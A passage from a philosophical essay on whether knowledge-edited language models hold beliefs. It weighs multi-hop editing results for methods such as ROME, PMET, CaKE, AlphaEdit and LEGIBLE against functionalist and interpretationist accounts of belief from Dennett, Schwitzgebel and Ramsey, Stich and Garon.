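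The answers that edited models give are more persuasive evidence. Zhang and colleagues used PMET, a variant of MEMIT, to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, and then asked the model two sets of about 300 two-hop questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers, where the correct answer is the original one before the edit and the new one after it.

| | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
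|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| After the edit | 64.3 | 2.9 |

They also counted how often the edited model still gave the *old* answer, using 3,000 MQuAKE questions with up to four hops. When the edited fact came at or near the end of the chain, old answers fell only slightly, from 44.3 percent of questions before editing to 41.9 percent afterwards. When it came at or near the start, old answers fell from 38.4 to 23.6 percent.

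Cohen and colleagues sorted a sample of ripple failures by hand and found that a minority were old answers, but the sample mixed several kinds of question. When the model has to identify the subject before using the edited fact, it often seems to retain and use the old fact.

### Failures that surviving copies don't explain

The same account predicts that editing the early layers will be enough when the edited fact comes first. When the model is asked for the river of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, the edited early layers should supply Rome, and the later layers should then look up Rome's river, which no edit has changed. The 64.3 percent in the table above fits this prediction, but other results don't. In the experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-J correctly answered only 28.3 percent of such questions after a ROME edit, although it usually knew both facts. On the 3,000 longer and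 more varied questions, PMET reached only 12.1 percent when the edited fact came first.

Some of these failures may have nothing to do with editing. Biran and colleagues collected between 202 and 595 prompts per model on which an *unedited* model could answer each hop separately but not the two together. They propose that the model identifies the bridge entity too late. It can name Lennon's spouse when "John Lennon" appears in the text because its early layers hold that fact, but its later layers may not hold it. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 when the model answered correctly and around layer 12 when it failed, though in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

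They tested this explanation with a technique called back-patching. They ran the prompt, recorded the vector at one word in a later layer, then ran the prompt again and inserted that vector at the same word in an earlier layer. The early layers could then process a vector that already contained the result of later computation. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for between 32 and 66 percent of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the word.

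A 32-layer model has 496 such choices, and the researchers had to check the answers to find out which ones worked. So the result shows that the model often contains the information it needs for the second hop, but not that it could normally access that information.

Back-patching also complicates the idea that copies of a fact survive an edit. It suggests that the later layers often lack a fact that the early layers hold, whereas the explanation of the Picasso question requires the later layers to hold a second copy. Both could be true of different facts. A model may have learned the capital of Spain well enough to look it up in early or late layers, and a less familiar fact only in the early ones. The unedited model would then already have failed on questions that need the less familiar fact in the late layers. Failing them after the edit would not show that the edit was incomplete, because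 there was no second copy to change. MQuAKE checked that GPT-J knew each fact separately, but not that it could answer the combined question, so the benchmark contains both kinds of case.

The model may also have learned the conclusion separately. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, describe an edit that moves the next Olympic Games from Japan to France. When asked which continent will host the Games, the model may still answer "Asia", because its training text linked those Games directly with Asia. Similarly, people often write that the Eiffel Tower is in France without mentioning Paris.

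Ju and colleagues searched Wikipedia for 3,000 chains from MQuAKE. For more than two thirds of the chains, the first subject and the final answer appeared together in at least one paragraph. Ju and colleagues attribute about 20 percent of the failures after multi-hop edits to shortcuts that link the first subject directly to the final answer. These failures tended to involve pairs that appeared together more often. Switching off the MLP units most involved in the frequent shortcuts reduced the number of these failures.

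But a shortcut is a different proposition from the edited fact. A person could remember both that the Tower is in Paris and that it is in France. Someone who learned that the Tower had moved to Rome would revise both beliefs, so a model that keeps the shortcut has still failed to draw an inference. However, that failure isn't evidence that the model's belief about the *city* had several parts.

### Editing more than one place

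If an unedited copy of the fact in the later layers causes the wrong answers, rewriting that copy should help. Zhang and colleagues built a method called IFMET to do this. It first makes the usual edit to layers 3 to 8, using a direct prompt such as "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits layers 16 to 20 at the last word of a two-hop prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

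On the 3,000 questions, answered without written reasoning, accuracy rose from 11.2 percent with PMET to 23.0 percent with IFMET. Most of the improvement came from edits at or near the end of the chain, as theory would predict. For those edits, accuracy rose from 6.5 to 33.4 percent, and the share of old answers fell from 41.9 to 24.3 percent.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the two-hop prompts alone explained the method's results, since those prompts could have given the model practice at the kind of question in the test. They left out one part of the method at a time and compared the results on a smaller set of questions.

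| Edit to GPT-J | Multi-hop questions | Direct recall of the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| PMET (early layers, direct prompt) | 15.9 | 88.2 |
| Early layers, direct prompt, then two-hop prompt | 15.1 | 99.6 |
| Early layers, then late layers, direct prompt both times | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Late layers only, two-hop prompt | 23.1 | 66.6 |
| IFMET (both layers, both prompts) | 28.4 | 99.6 |

Editing only the early layers with two-hop prompts didn't help, so practice with such prompts can't explain the gain on its own. Editing the late layers with a direct prompt helped very little, presumably because the model doesn't retrieve the fact there when it answers a direct question.

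He and colleagues tried a blunter approach in January 2026. They calculated separate ROME edits for the same fact at up to six layers of GPT-J, then loaded all the edited layers into one model. The average in this table weights the two kinds of question equally, and specificity comes from a separate test on CounterFact.

| Layers edited | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop | Average | Specificity |
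|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

Moving a single edit from layer 5 to layer 20 made the model worse at questions that need the fact early and better at questions that need it late, even though the later edit was much less reliable in general. When asked directly in different words, the model gave the new second-hop fact 79.7 percent of the time after an edit at layer 5 but only 28.1 percent after an edit at layer 20. Part of this drop probably occurs because different wordings of a question produce less similar keys in later layers. The average cosine similarity between the keys for two wordings fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

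With all six copies in place, average accuracy rose by 15.5 points, but the model still got more than two thirds of the two-hop questions wrong. The gain is also hard to interpret because it came entirely from questions about a second-hop edit, which a model biased toward the edited answer can get right without inference. The six copies greatly strengthened that bias. Specificity was 17.0, meaning that the model preferred the new answer to the true one for 83 percent of the similar subjects tested, as if an edit moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome had also moved the Louvre there. When the correct answer was a different word from the edited one, such as "Tiber" instead of "Rome", six copies did worse than one.

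### Training the whole path

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained the model on tasks that require the new fact at different stages of its computation, instead of choosing a few layers to rewrite. They first confirmed that two newer models use a bridge entity, such as France when the prompt asks for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. For that prompt, replacing the representation of France at the last word with one of China should change the answer to the renminbi. Swaps like this worked in 85 percent of cases with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and 97 percent with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

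Suppose the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. CaKE generates three kinds of training text:

- Plain statements of the fact in several wordings.
- Descriptions of three people in different coloured clothes, followed by a question about the citizenship of the one in green. The model has to identify the person before it can use the new fact, so it needs the fact in its later layers.
- Puzzles about a book in which Japan appears on page 6 and China on page 72, asking for the page that mentions this person's country. The model has to retrieve Japan early enough to take another step.

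CaKE then fine-tunes the model on this text, using LoRA to train small low-rank changes to the weights at every layer. On the false edits in MQuAKE, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answered 57.3 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly after CaKE, 17.6 percent after ROME and 23.2 percent after Yao and colleagues' own version of IFMET. It answered 27.6 percent correctly after LoRA training on the new facts without the extra tasks.

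However, the unedited model correctly answered only 27.0 percent of the questions about the original facts. If CaKE had only replaced every copy of the old fact with the new one, the edited model should have done about as well. It did twice as well, which suggests that the tasks also improved its ability to chain facts. One could therefore object that the method teaches a style of answer.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, select the weights more finely with a method called MCircKE. They compare a multi-hop prompt with a similar one about a different subject, and estimate how much each connection between the model's attention heads and MLPs contributes to the difference in the answers. They keep the few thousand highest-scoring connections, which they call a circuit, and train only the components these connections link. They use only the direct statement of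 the new fact as training text.

In GPT-2 XL, a model edited with ROME answered 61.5 percent of direct questions and 12.5 percent of multi-hop questions. With MCircKE, the scores were 73.9 and 49.0 percent. On GPT-J, MCircKE scored 59.3 percent on multi-hop questions, only slightly ahead of CaKE's 56.3. A test on 1,000 cases with the smaller GPT-2 Large compared different choices of what to train:

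| Components trained | Direct questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4 | 39.3 |
| MLPs only | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| A random selection of connections | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| The circuit | 73.2 | 67.7 |

Training every MLP should reach every copy of the fact stored in an MLP layer, but it did much worse on multi-hop questions than training the circuit, which includes attention. Zhao and colleagues infer that an edit must also change how the model routes the fact to where it is used. This is a problem for the simplest version of the scattered reading, in which edits fail only because some copies are left unedited. An attention head that carries a country's name to the end of a sentence contributes to many answers, so it would be odd to call it part of the belief about one country's capital.

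One reason for caution about these scores is that the researchers find the circuit using the chain of facts they later test. They do not train on the new answer to that chain, but they do choose the weights with that inference in mind. A believer, by contrast, can use a fact in inferences that nobody had in mind when she learned it.

### One belief in several parts, or several narrow beliefs?

Functionalism does not require whatever plays the role of a belief to be in one place. It can be a collection of states in layers 5 and 18 of a model, or a pattern of activity across distant parts of a brain. So the fact being stored in several places is not evidence that the model did not believe it.

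Researchers can change the parts one at a time, which is a problem for this view. Editing the early layers changes the answer about Spain's capital but not the answer about the capital of Picasso's country. Editing only the late layers improved multi-hop answers more than the early edit did, but left the model unable to state the new fact about a third of the time. After an ordinary edit, the early layers supply Hartford and the late layers supply Madrid, so it is hard to say what the model's belief about Spain's capital is. An opponent of this view can say that the model never had such a belief, only one state it used to answer questions naming Spain and another it used to answer questions describing it. Both states were narrow, like those Stich calls subdoxastic. Listing two narrow states together does not make them a belief, because by that standard a table with a separate entry for every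 possible question would believe everything in it.

A defender can reply that the two states play the role of a belief together. Before the edit, both supplied the answer "Madrid", and between them they made it available whether or not the question named Spain. Neither state did everything a belief does, but one part of a belief doesn't have to. Being able to alter one state without the other doesn't show that they were never a unit, since a surgeon could presumably do the same to parts of a brain.

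Suppose a shop keeps each customer's address in both its billing system and its delivery system. If a clerk changes only the billing entry, invoices go to the new address and parcels to the old one. Even so, the shop did have the customer's address on file before that mistake. The two entries counted as copies of one record because the shop normally updates both when a customer moves. If each department collected addresses separately and never passed on a change, it would be more accurate to say that the shop had two records that happened to agree.

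The normal procedure for a language model is training on text. If training on reports of a new capital changes what both the early and the late layers supply, the two states have a common source and tend to change together. They would then meet one of the commonsense theory's conditions for a belief, that evidence produces and revises it. If training changes only one of them, the opponent's description is better. An edit with ROME cannot settle this because it bypasses the normal procedure, as the clerk did.

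Yao and colleagues also tested LoRA training on plain statements of the new facts, which is closer to ordinary learning. On MQuAKE's real changes, such as a new prime minister, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answered 66.0 percent of the multi-hop questions after this training and 8.4 percent after ROME. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 90.6 percent, close to CaKE's 94.6. On the false edits, the larger model scored 53.2 percent and the smaller one 27.6. In these models, then, training on a new fact seems to reach many of the places that an edit to one layer misses, and more of them in the larger model.

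The same training worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could then answer only 35 percent of the direct questions about the false edits. In the older experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-J answered almost no multi-hop questions correctly after ordinary training on new facts. How far the copies change together may therefore depend on the model and the training.

A fact stored in several places need not be like a table of answers. A table needs a new entry for each question, but a few stored states could each help answer an open-ended range of questions, which is closer to what a belief does. CaKE's puzzles about clothes and page numbers improved answers to questions about capitals and heads of government, which suggests that whatever they changed in the model was fairly general. IFMET is less informative here because its two-hop prompts used the same kinds of relation as the test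 questions.

The view that a fact is stored in several places is therefore most convincing for facts that the unedited model could already use both early and late, and that ordinary training changes in both places. For those facts, showing that the edited site was not the whole belief does not show that it was only a retrieval pathway. If the model could use a fact only when the text named its subject, the edit had no second part to miss, and the retrieval view describes both the unedited and the edited model.

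## The view that editing writes a defective state

An edit might write new content in the wrong form, so that the model can output "Rome" but has nothing it can use to infer the country or the river. A test of the new state would then reveal little about the state it replaced, which may have supported those inferences. The argument that the edited site held no belief therefore depends on assuming that the edit changed only the site's content.

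It is reasonable to suspect that editing writes a defective state, given how editing methods work. ROME searches for a vector that makes one word more probable after one prompt. The original weights, by contrast, were shaped by all the training text that mentioned the Eiffel Tower, including passages about its country, river and visitors.

### Old conclusions that survive and new ones that never appear

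Suppose a researcher asks the edited model which river runs through the city where the Tower stands, and it answers "the Seine". ROME overwrote what the edited layer returns for the Tower's key, so the model must have reached this answer some other way. It may have a second copy of the fact that the Tower is in Paris, or a separate association between the Tower and the Seine. This inference holds even if the edit wrote "Rome" badly. It is weaker for fine-tuning, which spreads small changes over many weights and may leave some of the old content in place.

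If the model instead answers "the Danube", or says that it doesn't know, the old fact no longer supports the answer. One would expect this if the edited site used to contribute to the inference and now supplies something unusable, or if the edit did general damage. In either case, the missing answer doesn't show that the old state was cut off from inference.

Most of the ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues sorted by hand were of this less informative kind. Zhang and colleagues found with PMET that old answers survived much more often when the edited fact came late in a question's chain. The edited GPT-J gave the old answer to 43 percent of these questions when prompted to reason step by step, and to 42 percent when it answered directly. The lack of improvement is surprising because the written steps should name the subject and so activate the edit.

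### How often unedited models combine their own facts

A model's failure to draw a conclusion from an edited fact counts against the edit only if the model could have drawn the corresponding conclusion from the old fact. The control is therefore how often the unedited model combines facts it learned in its original training to reach a conclusion.

Yao and colleagues examined why unedited models fail at this, using two-hop questions for which the model knew both facts. For each question, they checked at which layers they could decode the bridge entity and the answer from the model's vectors. When LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answered correctly, they could decode the bridge entity at the last word of the prompt in 68 percent of cases, on average from about layer 13. For some bridge entities, the model could not answer the second step no matter which subject the question started from. They could decode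 these entities in only 18 percent of cases, and only from about layer 21.

In a third group, the model failed on one question but could use the same second fact when it started from a different subject. The bridge entity was readable at the last word in 60 percent of these cases, but the answer was readable there in only 23 percent. Yao and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity sometimes never reaches the last word and sometimes arrives too weakly to trigger the next step. Either problem can occur in an unedited model.

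Larger models have the same difficulty. Redwood Research published a test with questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" Answering immediately, without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but 100 percent is the wrong standard for an edited model when unedited models score this low.

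### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested how well models combine facts learned through fine-tuning. They invented characters and trained models on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with 30 wordings of each question and answer. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. For 450 of the 693 invented chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn the general procedure. The other 243 chains served as the test.

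The four models that Balesni and colleagues trained, among them Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose answer probabilities the researchers could measure, the correct answer was no more probable than the answer to a different question. The researchers named this failure the two-hop curse.

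The characters were fictional, so the models had no earlier beliefs about them, and surviving copies of old facts can't explain this failure. Layer order doesn't explain it either. The researchers trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, so that a single pass would reach them in the right order, but the model still could not combine them.

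The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and when only one of the facts was new. To test the case with one new fact, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language being Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and knew about 65 percent of the facts about the real entities, but it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome resembles this case, because the model already knows about Rome.

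Balesni and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Training on the first fact teaches the model to produce the bridge entity as an *output*, a vector that makes the next word likely to be "Scala". The second step needs the bridge entity as an *input*, a vector from which later layers can look up facts about Scala, and the output vector may not work for this. If so, written reasoning helps because it turns the output back into an input.

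### Fine-tuned facts against the model's own

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) applies this explanation to editing. It is a recent single-author preprint, and its best-scoring method, LEGIBLE, is Shi's own. Most of its experiments concern fine-tuning, not ROME or related methods.

Shi selected 213 MQuAKE questions whose first hop is the edited fact and whose second hop is a fact the model already had, so the answer is never the word that the edit trained the model to produce. For each edit, Shi fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the new statement and six paraphrases. The models then recalled the new fact at least 97 percent of the time. Before the edit, they recalled 86 to 91 percent of the second facts. This table gives the percentage of two-hop questions they answered correctly without written reasoning.

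| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 |

By this measure, the models' ordinary limits in chaining facts account for a large part of the failure after fine-tuning, because the unedited models also missed nearly half of the questions. But the models did 21 to 24 points worse on fine-tuned facts than on their own.

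Part of that difference may not be due to the writing. The control uses the original facts, so its second step concerns a different entity. After an edit that makes the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the second step is to recall the official language of Latvia, while in the control it is to recall that of Russia. The unedited model may also have used shortcuts to reach some of the original conclusions. Both differences probably favour the control.

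The scoring is lenient too, since it accepts an answer if the right name appears anywhere in the output for either of two forms of the question. Shi also applied a stricter score that rejects outputs naming the bridge entity or the old answer. Scores fell to between 30 and 37 percent for the unedited models and between 11 and 21 percent for the fine-tuned ones, so the unedited models still scored higher.

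### When the second step uses the bridge

To find out what goes wrong, Shi looked at the words in the question that describe the bridge entity, such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". In the middle layers, the vector at the end of this phrase should represent Rome.

An experiment by Shi located where the second step starts to use this vector. Shi ran an unedited model on a sentence like "This is about Rome" and recorded the vector at "Rome" in each layer. Shi then inserted one of these vectors at the end of the bridge phrase in a two-hop question. In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the right entity's vector between layers 2 and 10 raised accuracy from 6 percent to as much as 20 percent. Naming the entity in the text of the same questions gave 34 percent. Inserting the vector in much later layers had little or no effect.

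In another experiment, Shi found where the second step finishes. Shi took questions that the unedited model answered correctly and, from a certain layer upward, blocked all later words from drawing on the bridge phrase. Qwen2.5-7B kept 86 percent of its correct answers when the block began at layer 22 and 99 percent when it began at layer 24. Shi calls layers 2 to 24 of the model's 28 the reading window.

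After fine-tuning, the vector at the bridge phrase had not moved toward the new entity. Shi measured the squared distance between this vector and the new entity's vector, divided by the squared length of the entity's vector, so identical vectors score 0. At layer 24, the median distance rose from 0.70 before the edit to 0.79 after it. The vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one for 38 percent of questions, up from 23 percent before the edit. The measure must be noisy to give 23 percent for an unedited model, which has no reason to represent the new entity there.

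The wrong answers fit this view. After an edit that moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, the fine-tuned model still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated, a conclusion left over from the old fact. In other cases, the model repeated the new word from the edit, giving "Latvia" as the official language of Lipnitskaya's country. Such repetitions made up between a quarter and just over half of the errors after fine-tuning and CaKE.

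To repair the bridge, Shi then replaced its vector in the edited model with the unedited model's vector for the new entity. This test used fill-in-the-blank versions of the same 213 questions. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from between 21 and 28 percent, depending on the editing method, to 54 or 55 percent. It reached 35 to 45 percent on Llama-3 and 45 to 51 percent on Qwen3. Inserting the vector for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent.

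Shi concludes that the second step is intact and only the bridge is wrong. That goes a little too far, because the same insertion gave 68, 57 and 58 percent in the unedited models, and the edited models scored 7 to 22 points lower. Editing had probably damaged something besides the bridge. The insertion also bypasses the edited fact, since the researcher supplies Rome from outside. It shows that the model could still reason about Rome if it had the right vector, but not how close the edit came to producing one.

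### Training the bridge directly

LEGIBLE trains the model to produce that vector itself. It adds two terms to ordinary fine-tuning. For the Tower, the first applies to short descriptions such as "the city of the Eiffel Tower":

> read loss = ‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²

Here *h* is the edited model's vector at the end of the description, and *e* is the unedited model's vector for "Rome" in "This is about Rome". Both come from the layer where the reading window ends. If *e* were (3, 4) and *h* were (3, 2), the loss would be 4/25, or 0.16. Shi reports the same value as the median distance on Qwen2.5-7B test questions after training.

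The second term, the keep loss, has the same form but applies to three other subjects of the same relation, such as the Louvre, and penalizes any movement away from the unedited model's own vectors. The full objective is

> total loss = language-modelling loss + 3 × (read loss + keep loss)

Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on multi-hop questions rose to 71 percent, although the training text contained no such questions. This counts a correct answer to either form of the question. On the fill-in-the-blank form alone, accuracy was 63 percent, which is the figure comparable to the 54 or 55 percent from repairing the bridge by hand.

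Shi also tried changing only the target vector in the training procedure. Accuracy was 22 or 23 percent when the target was the direction that makes the model output the new word, and 25 to 27 percent when it was the word's input embedding. Neither target did better than plain fine-tuning, so adding another loss at the bridge isn't enough, and it matters which representation is used as the target.

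After LEGIBLE, however, the edited models kept only 46 to 66 percent of the correct answers they had previously given about other subjects of the same relation, which is still better than the 26 to 42 percent after plain fine-tuning. An edit to the Tower that also disrupts where a model places other monuments does not produce a well-behaved belief either.

### What this means for CaKE

The CaKE results of Yao and colleagues were among the best evidence that training can reach every place where a fact is needed. Shi argues that the benchmark makes it hard to see what CaKE improves. In 241 of the 300 two-hop test cases for Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer is the new object, the word that the edit taught. Plain fine-tuning already got 81 to 89 percent of such questions right across the three models. On the 213 questions where the answer is another word, CaKE did no better than plain fine-tuning.

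The overall advantage was small in these experiments as well. On two-hop questions of both kinds, CaKE scored 75 percent and fine-tuning 68 percent with Llama-3-8B. Yao and colleagues reported 57 percent for CaKE and 28 percent for fine-tuning with the same model. Their questions had up to four hops, and their baseline may have had fewer paraphrases to learn from, so the two results don't directly conflict. But if Shi is right, CaKE's high scores are weaker evidence of inference than they seemed.

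### AlphaEdit fails in the opposite place

The results above come from fine-tuning, so they may not apply to ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which work differently. Shi tested AlphaEdit separately, making one edit at a time. On the 213 questions, the edited models scored 53 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, 46 for Llama-3-8B and 48 for Qwen3-8B. The unedited models scored 54, 51 and 52 on the original facts, so on average the models used the new fact in the next step nearly as well as they had used the old one.

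After editing with AlphaEdit, the models still completed between 60 and 66 percent of the chains they had completed with their original facts, and they completed some that they had previously failed. These changes are less puzzling because the second step now concerned a different entity.

Shi's explanation is that AlphaEdit writes the new fact into the early MLP layers, where the model keeps its own facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bridge vector was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 68 percent of the reading window, although AlphaEdit never trains that vector. When Shi weakened LEGIBLE until it moved the bridge about as far as AlphaEdit had, its accuracy was almost the same, at 51 percent.

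AlphaEdit did very badly when the edited fact came last. The ranges here cover the three models.

| Method | Edited fact first, answer is another word | Edited fact last, answer is the new word |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 81–89% |
| AlphaEdit | 46–53% | 2–12% |
| LEGIBLE | 62–71% | 73–94% |

The first two methods fail in opposite places. The older experiments with ROME and PMET on GPT-J showed the same weakness on later hops. *ACE* (2026) also reports that edits fail worst when they involve an intermediate subject the question doesn't name.

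Each model stored a given fact in one way before the edits, so the difference between the first two rows must come from the editing methods. A researcher who had only fine-tuned the models might conclude that the stored fact could not support further steps, and one who had only used AlphaEdit might conclude that it could support them but was tied to the subject's name. Neither could safely attribute the pattern to how the model stored the fact before the edit.

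Fine-tuning's high scores in the last column may partly reflect a bias toward the new word, like the one He and colleagues found after ROME edits. The damage to other subjects of the same relation suggests such a bias.

AlphaEdit's low scores in that column are also hard to blame on a defective state. The model uses the new fact well enough when the question names the subject, but fails when it has to identify the subject itself. The edit seems not to affect questions that leave out the name, which fits the view that later layers hold another copy of the fact, or the view that the edited site was only ever used for questions containing the name. The defective-state view is most persuasive for fine-tuning and explains much less about locate-and-edit methods.

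### Rival explanations

No other group seems to have repeated Shi's editing experiments yet, but Shi reran a test from Balesni and colleagues that uses fictional people and real entities. On Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning scored 17 percent, close to the 20 percent Balesni and colleagues reported, and LEGIBLE scored 49 percent. The model answered 67 percent of the questions correctly when they named the real entity.

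Other researchers agree that new facts fail to reach the machinery for reasoning but disagree about why. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) argue that the new content is usable but sits in the wrong layers. They fine-tuned models on biomedical facts the models had not known. Qwen2.5-7B learned 99.6 percent of them but answered only 12.4 percent of questions that required chaining two facts. They then copied the model's own vector for the first entity from one layer to another, a test much like back-patching. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to 50.4 percent, compared with 19.4 percent when they copied a vector from an unrelated fact.

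As with back-patching, 50.4 percent is an upper limit, because finding the best layers required knowing the right answers. Still, the result is some evidence against the claim that fine-tuning writes a fact only as a word to output. If some layer already contains a vector that leads to the right answer, the model fails partly because that vector is in the wrong layer.

Dai and colleagues turned this into a training method that pulls the middle layers' vector for the subject toward the later layers' version. It nearly doubled chaining accuracy on two small Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20 percent on two small LLaMA models. Shi found that the same method did worse than plain fine-tuning, scoring 11 percent on Llama-3-8B. The conflict is unresolved, but in Shi's experiment the method also wiped out 93 percent of the unrelated facts checked, which suggests that the settings did not suit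 it.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) places the fault in the second hop instead. In its experiments, lower layers form a correct representation of the bridge entity, but upper layers have learned to turn entities into outputs and do not reason over them. Models always failed when the second hop did not follow the pattern of the training data. If this explanation holds generally, even a perfectly written bridge would not be enough. It may matter that Shi's second facts came from the models' original training, so the upper layers had already learned to use them.

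Two studies of how transformers learn such tasks support the idea that the form of the bridge entity's representation matters. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports that researchers can decode the bridge entity while a model is only memorizing facts, but that its representations are scattered at that stage and converge as two-hop reasoning appears. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) finds that a model can learn the two steps using unrelated features. Adding a trivial task to the training data, mapping each bridge entity to itself, led the model to combine the steps.

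### Were the original facts in better form?

The cleanest test of whether writing causes the failure would keep the content the same and change only how the model stores it. Shi tried this by retraining Qwen2.5-7B on true facts it already had. The equivalent for the Tower would be to fine-tune a model on the statement that the Tower is in Paris and then ask about the river.

The unedited model knew both facts needed for 203 of the two-hop questions in the test, and it answered 75 percent of those questions correctly. After fine-tuning on the true statements, it answered only 57 percent correctly, so the training made the model worse at using facts that the training had not changed. A ripple failure after fine-tuning therefore cannot, by itself, show that the original fact was unusable.

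When Shi rewrote the same true facts with LEGIBLE, accuracy rose to 89 percent. This is a problem for anyone who uses the defective-state view to defend the original state as a belief. If the model uses a fact better after it is rewritten in a better form, the original form had some of the same defect. Shi draws this conclusion and supports it with results from 1,302 books and other works whose authors Qwen2.5-7B could name. Just before the model named the author, the name was among the ten words its vector ranked highest in 78 percent of cases. At the end of a phrase such as "the person who wrote [title]", the name was among the top ten in at most 0.1 percent of cases at every layer Shi checked from 8 to 26.

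That measurement detects words the model is about to output, so it could miss an author represented in some other form. In a further test, inserting the model's own vector for the author at the bridge raised accuracy on 758 two-hop questions from 27 to 39 percent, which suggests that the representation was at least incomplete.

The original state was probably a better candidate for a belief than the one fine-tuning replaced it with, because the model could combine it with other facts more often. But on the 213 edited chains, the unedited models combined the facts correctly only about half of the time, even with lenient scoring. Blaming the edit for the ripple failures removes one reason to deny that the original weights held a belief, but it doesn't show that they held one.

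## The view that beliefs belong to the whole model

Some philosophers would reject the question of what the edited weights held, on which the retrieval, scattered and defective-state views disagree. They think a belief is a pattern in what a whole system does, and that weights explain a belief without holding it, just as a runner's muscles explain her speed without any of them holding it.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

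Daniel Dennett gave the best-known version of this account in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance toward something means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett thinks that if this strategy reliably predicts its behaviour, it has those beliefs, and there is no deeper fact to discover. In one of his examples, a designer says of a rival chess program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helps an opponent predict the program's moves, although no such rule is written in its code.

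Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On their definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) relies less on rationality. Schwitzgebel argues that believing something means having most of the dispositions that people associate with believing it. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris tends to say so, looks for it there, concludes that it is in France and feels surprised on hearing otherwise. Nobody knows how to test a language model for feelings of surprise, but researchers can test most of the other dispositions. A person with only some of the dispositions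 may be in between believing and not believing, and then the right way to answer "does she believe it?" is to describe which ones she has.

Schwitzgebel's account fits the edited model rather well. The model's outputs place the Tower in Rome and give directions past the Colosseum, but the model also outputs "the Eiffel Tower" when asked for the famous tower in Paris. On this account, the ripple failures are part of a description of what the model believes, not clues to the contents of some layer.

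Dennett and Schwitzgebel, unlike Lewis, do not require an internal state that plays the role of the belief. They can therefore say that the unedited model believed the Tower was in Paris even if no particular set of weights was that belief.

### Do beliefs have to be separable?

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argue that people ordinarily think of beliefs as more than a pattern. On this common-sense view, beliefs are functionally discrete states, each with its own content, that cause actions and other beliefs. They call this assumption propositional modularity. (Stich also wrote about subdoxastic states, but this Ramsey is not the Frank Ramsey of Ramsey sentences.)

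They support it with everyday examples. A man can wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. A woman may have two good reasons to go to her office, to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but go for only one of them. There seems to be a fact about which one it was.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon describe a small neural network that they trained to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur". The same connections store all 16. They trained a second network on those propositions and one more, and its weights differed throughout, with no identifiable part that corresponded to the extra proposition. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a given answer. They argue that if human minds work like this, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives of them. Dennett and Schwitzgebel can accept the description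 of the network but deny that common sense requires beliefs to be discrete states.

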